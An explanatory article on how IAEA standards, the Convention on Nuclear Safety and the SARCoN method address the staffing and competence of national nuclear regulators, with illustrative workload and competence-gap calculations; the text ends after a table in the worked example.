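# How the IAEA assesses the competence and staffing of nuclear regulators

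## Nuclear regulators and the IAEA's role in safety

A nuclear regulator is the national authority that licenses and inspects users of nuclear fuel and other sources of radiation, from power reactors to hospital X-ray rooms, and can order them to change what they do or to stop. In some countries several authorities share this work, so official documents use the term "regulatory body". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organization based in Vienna, publishes safety standards that many states have incorporated into their own regulations. It also organizes visits in which experts from several countries examine another country's regulator. Among other things, they assess whether the regulator has enough staff and whether the staff know enough to do the job.

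### What a regulator does

*Managing Regulatory Body Competence* (IAEA, 2013) lists five main functions of a regulator: review and assessment, authorization, inspection, enforcement, and writing regulations and guides. The IAEA's *GSG-13 Functions and Processes of the Regulatory Body for Safety* adds emergency preparedness and communication with the public.

In review and assessment, the regulator examines the operator's safety case, which is the set of documents and analyses in which the operator (an "authorized party" in IAEA language) argues that its plant will stay safe in normal running, foreseeable upsets and accidents. A typical task is to check whether the accident analysis for a proposed reactor covers the relevant combinations of failures and assumes sensible starting conditions, and how well its computer models agree with experiments.

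Authorization is the granting of written permission. For a complex plant, it is granted in steps, normally covering the choice of site, design, construction, commissioning, operation, decommissioning and the final release of the site. One of the most important decisions is whether to let the operator of a newly built reactor bring in the first nuclear fuel. The IAEA recommends that the regulator refuse until it has reviewed the commissioning test programme, assessed the final design and verified that the reactor was built to that design. Preliminary operating limits must also be in place.

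Inspectors then visit the plant. They may arrive unannounced, at any time of day or night, to see how it actually runs, and they may take measurements with the regulator's own instruments. For major facilities, many states reserve a quarter of inspection time for unplanned events.

If an inspector finds that an operator has been skipping required maintenance tests, the regulator can issue a written warning that names the breach, cites the rule and sets a deadline for correcting it. According to the IAEA, written warnings are the most common enforcement action and are enough in most cases. The more severe actions are fines, prosecution, an order to restrict or suspend operation, and revocation of the licence. Even after revoking a licence, the regulator must make sure that the operator carries on any activities needed to keep the closed plant safe.

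A regulator also needs staff who can write regulations. For example, a regulation may limit how much radioactivity can remain on a site when its operator gives it up, in becquerels per gram or per square centimetre. To derive such a limit, staff work out the dose that people could receive from direct radiation and from radioactive material they breathe in, eat or drink. The IAEA recommends a procedure for drafting any regulation, which includes an early check on whether the regulator has enough competent and experienced people to draft it.

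The functions support one another. Assessors who find a weak point in a safety case tell inspectors where to look, and inspectors' findings may lead assessors to re-examine the documents or may show that a rule needs changing. The effort should also match the risk, a principle the IAEA calls the graded approach, so a medical X-ray unit gets less scrutiny than a power reactor. A regulator that oversees a few dozen hospitals and one that oversees a fleet of reactors therefore perform the same five functions with very different staffs, and no single headcount would suit both.

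### Judging the operator's case

Prime responsibility for safety lies with the operator, and inspection by the regulator does not reduce it. The regulator still needs staff who know enough engineering to judge the operator's arguments, not just check that forms are complete, partly because the rules never cover everything. The IAEA accepts that even a fairly comprehensive set of requirements will leave out some aspects of safety, and that the regulator then has to judge the operator's proposal case by case against general principles. An operator may also depart from the regulator's published guidance if it can demonstrate that its own approach is equally safe, and the regulator's staff have to assess that demonstration.

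The other reason is that the operator wrote the safety case and wants it approved. Under the IAEA's requirements, the regulator has to satisfy itself that the operator's information is accurate and sufficient, and that experience or testing has proved any novel feature. It can do this partly through confirmatory calculations, in which its own analysts rework some aspect of the safety case to look for weaknesses and estimate the actual margin. If another country has already licensed the same design, the regulator may take that country's assessment into account, but it should still carry out its own.

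The IAEA notes that the amount of independent testing and measurement regulators do differs greatly between states, and depends partly on how well qualified the available staff are. A shortage of expertise may therefore lead a regulator to check less, without causing any visible failure.

Few regulators can employ a specialist in every field relevant to reactor safety, from seismology to software reliability. Many therefore use a technical support organization (TSO), an outside body that provides them with analysis. A TSO can offer computer models, laboratories and specialists that the regulator needs only occasionally. France kept its main TSO, the IRSN, separate from its regulator until it merged the two in January 2025.

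A regulator that uses a technical support organization (TSO) has to judge the TSO's work as well as the operator's. The IAEA recommends that a regulator never rely solely on the operator's assessments or solely on those it has commissioned from consultants and TSOs. It should have enough full-time staff who can either do the assessments themselves or evaluate those done for them. The IAEA calls a regulator with this ability an "intelligent customer". According to the IAEA's handbook on competence, this means the regulator's staff must be able to specify the work, choose a suitable contractor, supervise the job, and interpret the results for a regulatory decision. The consultants must also be independent of the operator and its contractors, which may be difficult in a country where most reactor specialists have worked for the same company.

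### Safety and safeguards

The IAEA's inspectors are well known, but they work mostly on safeguards rather than safety. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must conclude agreements that let the IAEA verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors compare a state's records of its nuclear material with what they count and measure on site, and use seals and cameras to keep watch between visits. If the agency's Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its agreement, the Board reports the matter to the UN Security Council.

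The IAEA's Statute, in force since 1957, authorizes the agency to set safety standards and provide for their application, but the IAEA's *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (2018) opens by stating that regulating safety is "a national responsibility". A safety review takes place at a government's request, and the government decides what to do with the reviewers' advice. The reviewers cannot close a reactor, withdraw a licence or order a parliament to hire more inspectors.

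A safeguards inspector wants to know whether all the plutonium is where the state declared it to be, while a safety reviewer may want to know whether the national regulator would notice a bad accident analysis. A state could do well on one question and badly on the other. Protection against theft and sabotage, which the IAEA calls nuclear security, is a third field with its own series of publications. These fields are easy to confuse because they overlap at the plant. When a national regulator reviews a facility, the IAEA expects it to consider the accounting for nuclear material alongside everything else.

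### Which documents bind whom

The IAEA publishes its safety advice in six types of document. The first three in the table are the safety standards, which form a strict hierarchy. The other three support the standards and have no fixed order.

| Class | Content | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Fundamentals | The basic safety objective and principles | Principles |
| Safety Requirements | What governments, regulators and operators must do to meet the principles | "shall" |
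| Safety Guides | Recommended ways of meeting the Requirements | "should" |
| Safety Reports | Practical examples and detailed methods | Description of good practice |
| TECDOCs | Technical documents on particular subjects | Description |
| Services Series | Guidelines for the IAEA's review missions and other services | Procedure |

Safety Requirements use the word "shall", but for most purposes they are not law. Under the Statute, the standards bind the IAEA in its own operations, and they bind a state only in operations that the IAEA assists. Otherwise they have legal force in a country only if that country gives it to them, usually by copying or citing them in its own regulations. Safety Guides are less strict, since a regulator may take an equivalent measure instead of the recommended one. The documents in the lower half of the table are not binding. The IAEA states in its handbook on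 competence, a Safety Report, that the only mandatory sentences are those quoted from Safety Requirements. The rest is expert opinion, based partly on a questionnaire that 20 regulators answered.

The IAEA's safety standards address staffing at every level. The Fundamentals include the principle that a state needs an independent, competent and fully resourced regulator. Requirement 18 of the IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016), a Safety Requirements document better known as GSR Part 1, covers the regulator's staffing and competence. The matching Safety Guide is the 2018 document on organization and staffing, and the competence handbook supplies a method.

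Member states play a large part in writing the safety standards that the IAEA later uses to assess their regulators. They nominate experts to the committees that review each draft and can comment on the text before a commission of senior national officials endorses it. Their involvement gives the standards authority and probably also keeps them general.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) is a treaty and places a firmer obligation on states. They adopted it at a conference that the IAEA convened in Vienna, and it entered into force in October 1996. It covers only land-based civil nuclear power plants, not research reactors or radiation sources in hospitals. Article 8 requires each party to establish or designate a regulatory body with "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources to fulfil its assigned responsibilities". The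 article also requires each party to separate the regulator's functions effectively from those of any organization that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

This is binding law, but the parties did not define its key term, "adequate", or provide for penalties. In the preamble they call the treaty an "incentive Convention", and the incentive is having to explain themselves to other governments. Each party writes a national report on how it has met its obligations, and the parties discuss these reports at review meetings, which they must hold no more than three years apart. The IAEA serves as secretariat and does not judge the reports. The debates are confidential, and the public gets a summary that the parties must adopt by consensus.

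The tenth review meeting, in April 2026, gives an idea of how much pressure this puts on governments with nuclear programmes, which are examined by people who know the subject. According to the *Summary Report* (2026) by the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, 87 of the 98 parties attended. Before the meeting, the parties sent one another 5,481 written questions and answered all but 79. They then met in seven country groups, each with a mix of large, small and non-nuclear states, and identified 164 challenges and 57 suggestions for individual countries.

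Participation was uneven, though. Thirteen parties submitted no national report, and 33 asked no written questions. The missing reports matter less than they might seem to, because none of the thirteen parties has a nuclear power plant. The parties also acknowledged that different groups evaluated countries by different methods and reached different kinds of result, despite new checklists meant to make the groups consistent.

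The Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety drew five common issues from the discussions, and staffing came first. They described an ageing workforce, difficulty passing expertise to the next generation, and trouble attracting and keeping qualified people, both in regulators and in the industry. They added that a regulator needs stable funding to address these problems and to stay independent. The summary does not name the countries with the worst shortages.

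Competent staff can also be powerless for reasons unrelated to recruitment. The UK government argued in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that Russia's presence at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant prevents the Ukrainian authorities from exercising effective control there, and so from meeting their Article 8 obligations.

### How many people, and with what competence

Judging whether a regulator's resources are "adequate" requires deciding how many people it needs and what they must be able to do. A regulator can fill every post and still have nobody who can check a severe-accident analysis. If it has only one person who can, however skilled, it may struggle when two operators submit safety cases in the same month.

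The IAEA uses three instruments to address the competence and staffing of nuclear regulators. Its standards set out what a regulator should have and do. SARCoN (Systematic Assessment of Regulatory Competence Needs), a method with accompanying software, lets a regulator compare the competence its tasks require with what its staff have. Under the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), a government can invite a team of experts from other countries to compare its regulator with the standards and report their findings.

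## What IAEA standards require on staffing

The IAEA requires every regulator to have enough competent staff, but leaves each regulator to work out how many people it needs. The requirement is in GSR Part 1 (2016), a Safety Requirements document, and most of the advice on meeting it is in GSG-12 (2018), the Safety Guide on organization and staffing. Countries preparing their first nuclear power plant can also use SSG-16, *Establishing the Safety Infrastructure for a Nuclear Power Programme* (2020).

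### The requirements in GSR Part 1

Under Requirement 18 of the IAEA's GSR Part 1, a regulator must employ "a sufficient number of qualified and competent staff" for the nature and number of the facilities and activities it regulates. The nature of the facilities matters as well as their number because one old reprocessing plant may need more attention than several identical reactors. In GSG-12, the IAEA adds that sufficient staffing contributes to the regulator's independence. Without staff who can check an operator's calculations, a regulator has to accept them, whatever its legal powers.

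Three paragraphs under Requirement 18 set out specific duties. Paragraph 4.11 requires a human resources plan that states how many staff the regulator needs and what knowledge, skills and abilities they must have to perform all its functions. Under paragraph 4.12, the plan must also cover recruitment and, where relevant, the rotation of staff between posts, and include a strategy for making up for the departure of qualified people.

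Paragraph 4.13 requires the regulator to have a process for developing and maintaining competence, including a training programme based on an analysis of the competence it needs. The programme must cover the technology and the regulator's own procedures for assessing applications, inspecting facilities and enforcing the rules.

Under Requirement 16, the regulator must organize itself and manage its resources in proportion to the radiation risks, which is the graded approach applied to staffing. A regulator could therefore have enough people in total and still fail the requirement, for example if most of them inspected dental X-ray machines while two people covered a power reactor.

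Requirement 11 requires the government to provide for "building and maintaining the competence of all parties" with responsibilities for safety. SSG-16 lists these parties as the regulator, the operator, research organizations, outside support organizations, industry and firms that provide technical services. In a small country, they may all compete for the same few dozen graduates. A regulator cannot open a university department, and many regulators cannot set staff salaries. A regulator's staff shortage may therefore be the fault of its own planning (Requirement 18) or of the government (Requirement 11), and the remedy depends on which.

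### The people a regulator should hire

The IAEA's GSG-12 recommends that most of a regulator's technical staff have an appropriate academic degree, supplemented by specialized training or work experience. The regulator should also employ specialists in human and organizational factors, who can judge matters such as a plant's leadership and safety culture. Inspectors of major facilities should have relevant work experience, preferably at similar facilities.

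That last recommendation often points to people who work for the operator, which creates two difficulties. The first is pay. The IAEA recommends grades, salaries and conditions that make it easier for the regulator's staff to deal with operators and that reinforce their independence and authority. An inspector on a junior grade may find it hard to challenge a plant director. The IAEA tells regulators to stay competitive with other employers but does not tell them to match the operator's salaries. It lists pensions, status, career development and office location as factors to consider.

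The other difficulty is conflict of interest. Regulators should not place people who come from an operator in roles that might compromise the regulator's independence. In a country with only one operator, the person who knows a reactor best may have helped write its safety case, and so should probably not review it.

According to the IAEA, established regulators can generally recruit people with the right degrees and work experience, but these recruits are unlikely to know how to regulate unless they come from another regulator. New staff should have limited tasks and work under supervision until they have completed initial training and the regulator has evaluated their performance. The number of filled posts therefore overstates what a regulator can do, especially after a wave of hiring.

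The IAEA advises regulators to plan who will succeed key managers and senior technical staff as the workforce ages, and to record what these people know before they leave. Some of that knowledge is tacit. For example, an inspector who has visited the same plant for twenty years may know which past repairs should be checked again, even if nobody has written this down.

### Why there is no staff-per-reactor ratio

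None of these documents specifies how many staff a regulator needs for each reactor. GSG-12 says only that the right number depends on the types and numbers of facilities, the regulatory approach, the legal arrangements and how much the regulator uses outside experts. The IAEA's 2013 competence handbook says that in countries new to nuclear power, senior managers have to set the headcount using their own judgement.

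The number of staff a regulator needs can depend heavily on its regulatory approach. Some regulators write detailed technical rules and check that operators follow them. The IAEA notes in SSG-16 that writing and updating such rules takes a lot of the regulator's resources. Other regulators set safety goals and let the operator choose how to reach them. They need fewer rules, and so fewer people to write them, but they need more experienced staff to assess the operator's arguments. It may be hard for them to tell whether the operator's measures are good enough unless their own staff, their outside experts and the operator's staff are all highly competent.

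Regulators also differ in how much they check and how closely, and they could differ even if they oversaw identical reactors. One may check every component that matters for safety, while another concentrates on the most important ones. Some mainly audit the operator's management system, and others prefer to repeat the safety analyses themselves.

Published headcounts are also hard to compare because they depend on where a country employs its experts. When France merged the IRSN, its main technical support organization, into its regulator in January 2025, most of the IRSN's experts joined the regulator's staff. The merger added no reactors and hardly any expertise to the country, but the regulator's staff per reactor would be very different before and after it. This ratio would also depend on whether the regulator covers hospitals, transport and waste, and on whether a separate authority does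 part of the work.

Rough estimates exist for particular situations. According to *Staffing, Training, and Technical Support for Startup of a Nuclear Safety Regulatory Program*, an undated planning paper that is not an IAEA standard, a country without nuclear power needs about 40 regulatory staff to license its first reactor and about 30 more when it begins licensing the second, which lowers the average to about 35 per reactor. These figures are for licensing, when the regulator has to review an entire design, and should not be applied to a large fleet that has been running for decades.

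Because IAEA standards set no staffing ratio, a government that wants to keep its regulator small can say that the present number of staff is sufficient, and critics have no IAEA figure to cite against it. They can still ask how the regulator arrived at its number.

### Turning tasks into a headcount

The IAEA's guide GSG-12 outlines how a regulator can work out the number of staff it needs. The regulator should identify the tasks that its functions involve and the competences those tasks require, then use the results to determine its workload and hence its resources. The guide contains no worked calculation, so the example below illustrates the process with invented figures and ordinary workload arithmetic, not an IAEA formula.

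Suppose that a regulator oversees four power reactors on two sites, plus several hundred hospitals and factories that use radiation sources. Its managers expect this work in a normal year:

| Task | Number per year | Staff hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections at reactor sites | 120 | 100 | 12,000 |
| Inspections of hospitals and factories | 150 | 20 | 3,000 |
| Major safety reviews | 6 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
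| Reviews of minor plant changes | 80 | 75 | 6,000 |
| New or revised regulations and guides | 4 | 750 | 3,000 |
| Enforcement cases | 20 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Total | | | 39,000 |

The hours for an inspection include preparation and the report, and cover everyone who takes part.

A full-time employee with a 40-hour week has 2,080 paid hours a year. Leave, public holidays and sickness take 280 of them, training takes 180, emergency exercises and on-call duty take 90, and meetings and administration take 230. That leaves 1,300 hours for the tasks in the table. Dividing 39,000 hours by 1,300 gives 30 technical staff, not counting managers, lawyers and administrators.

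The least certain figure is probably the 2,000 hours for a major safety review. With the same reactors, if the regulator's analysts repeat the operator's accident calculations and spend 4,000 hours on each review, the yearly total rises to 51,000 hours and the regulator needs about 39 people. If it instead pays a technical support organization for the analysis, and its own staff spend 500 hours per review specifying the work and judging the result, the total falls to 30,000 hours and it needs about 23 people.

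Without the 180 hours of training, each person would have 1,480 hours for other tasks, and the number of staff needed would drop from 30 to about 26. The IAEA acknowledges that regulators often come under pressure to cut or delay training because of short-term needs, and asks managers not to let this unduly disrupt the training programme.

The calculation also treats all hours as interchangeable, although a seismologist cannot do a chemist's work. In the example, major and minor reviews take 18,000 hours, or about 14 people. Suppose these reviews require 12 specialisms and the regulator wants two people in each, so that nobody is irreplaceable. If each person covers one specialism, the regulator needs 24 reviewers instead of 14, and the total rises from 30 to about 40. If each person can cover two, 12 reviewers are enough to cover the specialisms, but the regulator still needs about 14 to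 cover the hours. Small regulators are the most likely to have this problem, because they need much the same range of knowledge as large ones but have less work in each specialism.

Turnover also increases the number of staff needed. If two of the 30 leave every year and each replacement takes three years to become fully productive, six are still learning at any time. If each of them does half the work of an experienced colleague, the regulator is short by the equivalent of three people, even with every post filled.

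The 90 hours in the example cover emergency practice and on-call duty, but not the response to an actual emergency. No regulator could afford to employ a full team only for emergencies, and the IAEA recommends giving emergency duties to staff within the routine organization and, if necessary, diverting them from their normal work. If the invented regulator had to fill eight positions in an emergency centre around the clock, in eight-hour shifts, it would need 24 of its 30 technical staff every day. Most inspections and reviews would stop until the emergency was over.

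An outsider who doubts the figure of 30 has to challenge the assumptions behind it. Time records from past reviews would show whether 2,000 hours is realistic, and a list of overdue inspections would suggest that an estimate in the table is too low. A regulator that cannot produce such a table has a weaker case for its headcount, large or small.

### How much work a regulator may outsource

The IAEA sets no maximum share of work that a regulator may outsource. In GSG-12, it accepts that a regulator may need outside help with an unexpected application, a special project or a second opinion, and that it may permanently outsource activities that are complex, specialized or infrequent. However, the guide restricts how far the regulator can reduce its own staff.

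Even if a regulator uses outside experts, it should have enough staff of its own to run the regulatory system without depending on their immediate help. For example, an operator might report a crack in an important pipe on a Friday evening. The regulator may want a materials laboratory to examine the metal the following week, but someone on its own staff has to be able to decide that night whether the reactor may keep running.

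The regulator must also be an intelligent customer, able to specify, supervise and judge the work it buys. GSG-12 adds that the regulator's staff should be able to recognize a problem and decide whether it calls for outside help. They should supervise the outside experts without steering them towards a particular answer. The regulator remains fully responsible for any decision based on the experts' advice, and should keep records of how it dealt with differences of professional opinion.

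Consultants may need to talk to the operator. The IAEA says the regulator should approve and supervise these contacts, and that consultants should not say or do anything the operator could mistake for a regulatory demand. Otherwise, the operator might change its plant because of a remark by someone with no legal authority.

The regulator should also check that its consultants are independent. A firm may have a financial tie to the nuclear industry or be advising a reactor vendor on the same issue in another country. The IAEA recommends that regulators eliminate actual conflicts of interest and address potential ones. If a provider has separate units working for the regulator and for operators, the regulator should verify that the units are actually separate. If it cannot verify this or any equivalent safeguard, it should seek another provider's opinion.

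A regulator usually hires an expert because it lacks the expertise itself, yet it has to judge whether the expert is any good. The IAEA's guidance only partly solves this problem. It suggests checking whether an individual has done similar work satisfactorily or is recommended by other experienced experts, and looking at an academic's publications. These signs of reputation would help a regulator avoid an obviously unsuitable consultant, but they would not reveal a mistake in a good consultant's report. To find one, the regulator needs someone on its staff who could have done at least part of the analysis.

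In SSG-16, the IAEA warns regulators against relying too much on outside advice when experts' analyses of improbable but very serious events conflict, particularly for external hazards with large uncertainties. It recommends that the regulator make a conservative decision in such cases. For example, if two consultants gave very different estimates of the largest earthquake a site could experience, the regulator could require the stronger design without first settling the scientific argument.

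### Countries building their first plant

A country new to nuclear power has to build a competent regulator while the project it will regulate is already under way. SSG-16 sets out 197 recommended actions for this period, grouped into three phases, and assumes that the country starts with no nuclear power regulator. The IAEA estimates that going from first considering nuclear power to starting the first plant takes 10 to 15 years under optimum conditions, though its average durations for the phases add up to 11 to 20 years.

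| Phase | Average length | What the country can do at the end | Staffing expected of the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the decision | 1–3 years | Decide whether to adopt nuclear power | Future senior staff identified and learning about nuclear regulation |
| 2. Preparation | 3–7 years | Invite bids or negotiate a contract | Senior managers in post at the start, then gradual recruitment of people who can specify safety requirements and review the site |
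| 3. Construction | 7–10 years | Commission and operate the plant | A team for the construction licence at the start, inspectors soon after, and full staffing before commissioning |

In Phase 1 the government handles most of the staffing work. It should identify the competences needed for nuclear safety and roughly how many experts are needed, and find out whether the country's universities and training centres can train them. The IAEA lists 18 fields to check, from reactor physics and thermal hydraulics to behavioural science and emergency management. Some trainees will have to go abroad, so the strategy should include arrangements for their return. Otherwise the country may pay to train experts who then work elsewhere.

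Before recruiting in Phase 2, the regulator should consider whether it will write detailed rules or set goals, because this affects how many people it needs and what qualifications they must have. Its staff then have to be able to specify safety requirements before the country invites bids. Otherwise, the country may sign a contract for a reactor and later discover that its regulator wants changes. The government should also check that the regulator has been able to attract good people, who may have better offers from the future operator.

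Staffing is hardest at the beginning of Phase 3, when the operator applies for a construction licence. The regulator must review the preliminary safety analysis of an entire plant, which requires specialists in many technical fields. According to the IAEA's competence handbook, a new regulator will probably not have all of them yet. Staff need several years to reach the specialist level, and some regulators report that becoming a senior specialist takes several more. Since Phase 2 lasts three to seven years, anyone who will review the application unaided should ideally join near the start of that phase, before the country has chosen a reactor.

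The handbook describes three ways for a regulator to get the expertise it lacks: recruit experienced people from other organizations at home or abroad, contract outside experts, or train its own staff. Most new regulators will probably need some of each. Recruits from abroad bring technical knowledge but still have to learn the national law. A regulator can contract outside experts quickly, but it has to be able to evaluate their work. Training builds a permanent workforce but is too slow to be the only method.

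New regulators have relied particularly on the regulator of the country that sells the reactor, or on another that has already licensed the same design. That regulator can send experienced staff to help with training and take in the new regulator's staff to learn on the job. Many countries have also adopted the seller's regulations. The IAEA sees advantages in this, since the supplier knows the rules and a regulator has already licensed the plant under them. But the importing country then has to keep up with every change in another country's rules, and may have to reconcile two systems if it later buys from a different country. There may also be a conflict of interest if the selling country's government is promoting the export. The IAEA's GSG-12 includes national and commercial interests among the conflicts that a regulator should look for in its advisers.

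The regulator should rely less on outside support as construction proceeds. The IAEA expects it to be adequately staffed and operational, with only limited outside support, before commissioning begins. During construction, inspectors check whether the builders are following the licence and the industrial codes for the design. Once the plant is running, they check how the operator runs it. Some of the people hired to inspect construction will need retraining to inspect operation.

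### Revisions under way

The current editions of GSR Part 1, GSG-12 and SSG-16 date from 2016, 2018 and 2020, and the IAEA is revising several related standards. In spring 2025 it asked member states to comment on draft guides on the licensing of nuclear installations and on how regulators learn from experience, according to *Drafts Safety Standards posted for official comment by Member States*, a notice from the industry body WNTI to its members. By August 2025, *IAEA Safety Standards Series (NUSSC)*, a list kept by the German technical safety organization GRS, included revisions of the Requirements on emergency preparedness and on site evaluation. In March 2026, an IAEA list showed that new Requirements on nuclear power plant design were at the planning stage. These documents affect staffing indirectly, through the tasks they give regulators. If the new licensing guide called for an extra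 review that took 2,600 hours a year, the regulator in the example would need two more people, although the wording of Requirement 18 would not change.

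## How regulators map staff competence and find gaps

A regulator that has calculated it needs 30 technical staff still has to find out whether the 30 people it employs can do the work. The IAEA's method for this is SARCoN, in which the regulator's own managers and staff estimate the competence that tasks require and the competence that people have, so the accuracy of the result depends on how well they judge themselves.

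### From a training framework to a gap analysis

SARCoN grew out of work on training. The IAEA published *Training the staff of the regulatory body for nuclear facilities* (TECDOC-1254) in 2001, when many universities had closed their nuclear engineering departments and few young people were entering the field. The report sorted the competence a regulator needs into four groups and reproduced examples from Canada, Finland, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Canadian material included separate competence profiles for three levels of inspector.

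In 2009 the IAEA set up a steering committee to advise it on helping states manage their regulators' competence. The committee asked for a report that would treat competence as part of a regulator's ordinary management system. The IAEA published the report in 2013 as Safety Report 79, the competence handbook. It replaced the 2001 document and extended the approach from nuclear facilities to everything a regulator might oversee, including hospitals and factories that use radiation sources.

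The IAEA's *Methodology for the Systematic Assessment of the Regulatory Competence Needs (SARCoN)* (2014), or TECDOC-1757, describes SARCoN in full for regulators of nuclear installations. The IAEA (2019) added a companion volume, TECDOC-1860, for regulators of radiation facilities. Requirement 18 calls for an analysis of competence needs, but a regulator does not have to use SARCoN for it.

The steering committee's tenth meeting brought together regulators from 27 countries. Participants noted that a few countries had a strategy for educating and training regulatory staff and that many others had begun working on one, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says national strategies needed for regulatory competence*.

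### Knowledge, skills and attitudes

In the handbook, the IAEA defines competence as the combination of knowledge, skills and attitudes (KSAs) a person needs for a particular job. A skill is a learned capacity to perform a task to a specified standard. Attitudes include a person's values, opinions and ways of thinking. The IAEA concedes that attitudes cannot be taught entirely by direct means, because they depend partly on the organization's culture.

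Requirement 18 instead lists "knowledge, skills and abilities". The different last word matters because an inspector may be able to tell a plant director that a repair is inadequate but still avoid saying so.

The handbook groups KSAs into 18 competence areas, and the areas into four quadrants:

| Quadrant | Competence areas |
|---|---|
| 1. Legal, regulatory and organizational basis | Legal basis; regulatory policies and approaches; regulations and guides; management system |
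| 2. Technical disciplines | Basic, applied and specialized science and technology |
| 3. Regulatory practices | Review and assessment; authorization; inspection; enforcement; development of regulations and guides |
| 4. Personal and behavioural competences | Analytical thinking and problem solving; personal effectiveness and self-management; communication; team work; management and leadership; safety culture |

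Each area contains several KSAs. The legal basis area includes an understanding of the powers of the regulator and its staff. Inspection includes the ability to recognize when an operator must correct a breach at once because a serious event is imminent. Team work includes the ability to stay committed to the team's objectives even when colleagues do not support one's ideas. A short written test could check whether someone knows the regulator's legal powers. To check whether someone stays committed to the team after such a disagreement, a manager would have to watch how they behave.

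The IAEA's three technical areas differ in depth. Basic science and technology covers 12 broad fields, such as physics and earth sciences, that people usually study at university. Applied science and technology covers nine, including reactor technology and radiation protection. Specialized science and technology covers 18 narrower subjects, such as severe accident analysis, fire protection and site evaluation. A seismologist who joins from a university will know earth science but may never have judged whether a reactor could withstand an earthquake at a particular site.

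### Which functions need which competences

The IAEA also links each of a regulator's five main functions to the competence areas it typically requires. The table below summarizes these links.

| | Review and assessment | Authorization | Inspection | Enforcement | Regulations and guides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and organizational areas | All except legal basis | All | All | All | All |
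| Technical areas | All | None | All | None | All |
| Practice areas | Review and assessment | Authorization; review and assessment | Inspection; enforcement | Enforcement | Development of regulations and guides |
| Personal areas | All except management | All | All | All except team work and management | All |
| Areas required, out of 18 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 9 | 14 |

By this count, inspectors need the widest range of competence. They have to understand the plant, the law and the people they interview, and often decide on the spot whether a problem can wait. The links are based on expert judgement, and the IAEA expects regulators to adjust them to their own organization.

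The entries for authorization and enforcement are surprising because, taken literally, they mean that the people who grant licences and penalize operators need no specific competence in science or engineering. But the IAEA adds in a footnote that it expects enforcement staff to have "a baseline of technical skills". The same footnote appears under the handbook's detailed table of authorization tasks and still mentions only enforcement staff, perhaps because someone copied it from one table to the other. The handbook therefore gives no explicit technical minimum for licensing staff.

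The table probably leaves out technical competence because assessors judge the operator's technical arguments and licensing staff use their conclusions. That may work in a regulator large enough to have separate assessors. However, the handbook's enforcement tasks include judging how much a breach matters for safety, which seems hard to do for a corroded pipe without knowing something about corrosion. If a regulator copied the table into its job descriptions, its enforcement staff could end up relying on colleagues for the most important part of the decision.

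### Building competence profiles

SARCoN has three processes: building competence profiles, finding gaps and repeating the assessment. Gil Martin (2016) explains them step by step in *Systematic Assessment of Regulatory Competences (SARCON)*, a presentation for an IAEA workshop in Rabat.

To build the profiles, managers start with the functions of an organizational unit, which they take from the law, the unit's mandate and the regulator's management system. They then break each function into tasks and record which unit leads each task and which units support it. For example, the review and assessment function includes the task of examining an operator's safety analysis report for possible breaches of the rules.

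Next, the managers decide what level of competence each task requires. They can do this for each of the 18 areas or, in more detail, for each KSA. The handbook defines three levels:

- Basic: general competence in the area.
- Medium: enough competence for routine cases.
- High: the competence needed for more sophisticated cases, or for work at the strategic level of the regulator.

Managers mark a competence area as not applicable if the task does not require it. In a sample template by Gil Martin, one task requires high competence in regulations and in review and assessment, medium competence in applied and specialized technology, basic competence in the legal basis, and none in inspection or enforcement.

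Finally, managers assign tasks to posts, and posts to individuals or units. A post's profile follows from its tasks. If one task needs medium competence in radiation protection and another needs high competence, the person in the post presumably needs high competence. Gil Martin illustrates this step with a matrix of about 30 posts, each with between 11 and 22 tasks. The task numbers run up to 212.

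Profiles are useful even before a regulator looks for gaps. The regulator can include them in job advertisements, and new employees can use them to see what their job will eventually require.

### Finding the gaps

In the second process, staff rate their own levels for the tasks in their profiles, and managers support them and review the ratings. Gil Martin advises staff and managers to discuss any differences. Interviews can supplement the ratings, and people who do similar work can rate themselves as a group. The IAEA also suggests using performance reviews, since employees and managers already discuss strengths and weaknesses there.

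A training coordinator then compares the existing levels with the required ones. The SARCoN software contains questions on the KSAs in each area, collects the answers and displays the gaps. Managers prioritize the gaps by their importance for safety and the risk they pose to the regulator's objectives. They can choose among five remedies: training, reassigning work or people, recruitment, outside support, and knowledge networks, through which regulators share material and experience.

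The third process is to repeat the assessment. Gil Martin recommends repeating it every three years to account for changes in the organization and to see whether people have acquired the competence they lacked. In the handbook, the IAEA adds that a regulator should reassess competence after a substantial change, such as a reorganization or a new regulatory function, without waiting for the next round.

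### A worked example

Suppose an operator submits a new seismic safety case for an old reactor, and a unit of three people has to review it. The people, levels and calculations below are invented. The scores are 0 for no competence, 1 for basic, 2 for medium and 3 for high. The example uses one competence area from each quadrant.

Ana is a seismologist who joined recently from a university. Ben, a mechanical engineer, has reviewed safety cases for fifteen years. Chloe is a former inspector who writes clearly and deals well with operators.

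| Competence area | Required | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations and guides | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Specialized science and technology (seismic hazards) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Review and assessment | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Communication | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A person's gap is the required level minus their own level, or zero if they meet or exceed the requirement. Ben's 3 in regulations therefore does not make up for his 1 in seismic hazards.

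The unit's gap is harder to determine because the handbook allows managers to combine individual gaps at any level of the organization but gives no formula. One reasonable rule is to compare the required level with that of the most competent person in the unit, since the three will work on the review together.

| Competence area | Ana's gap | Ben's gap | Chloe's gap | Sum of individual gaps | Unit's gap |
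|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations and guides | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Seismic hazards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Review and assessment | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Communication | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 1 |

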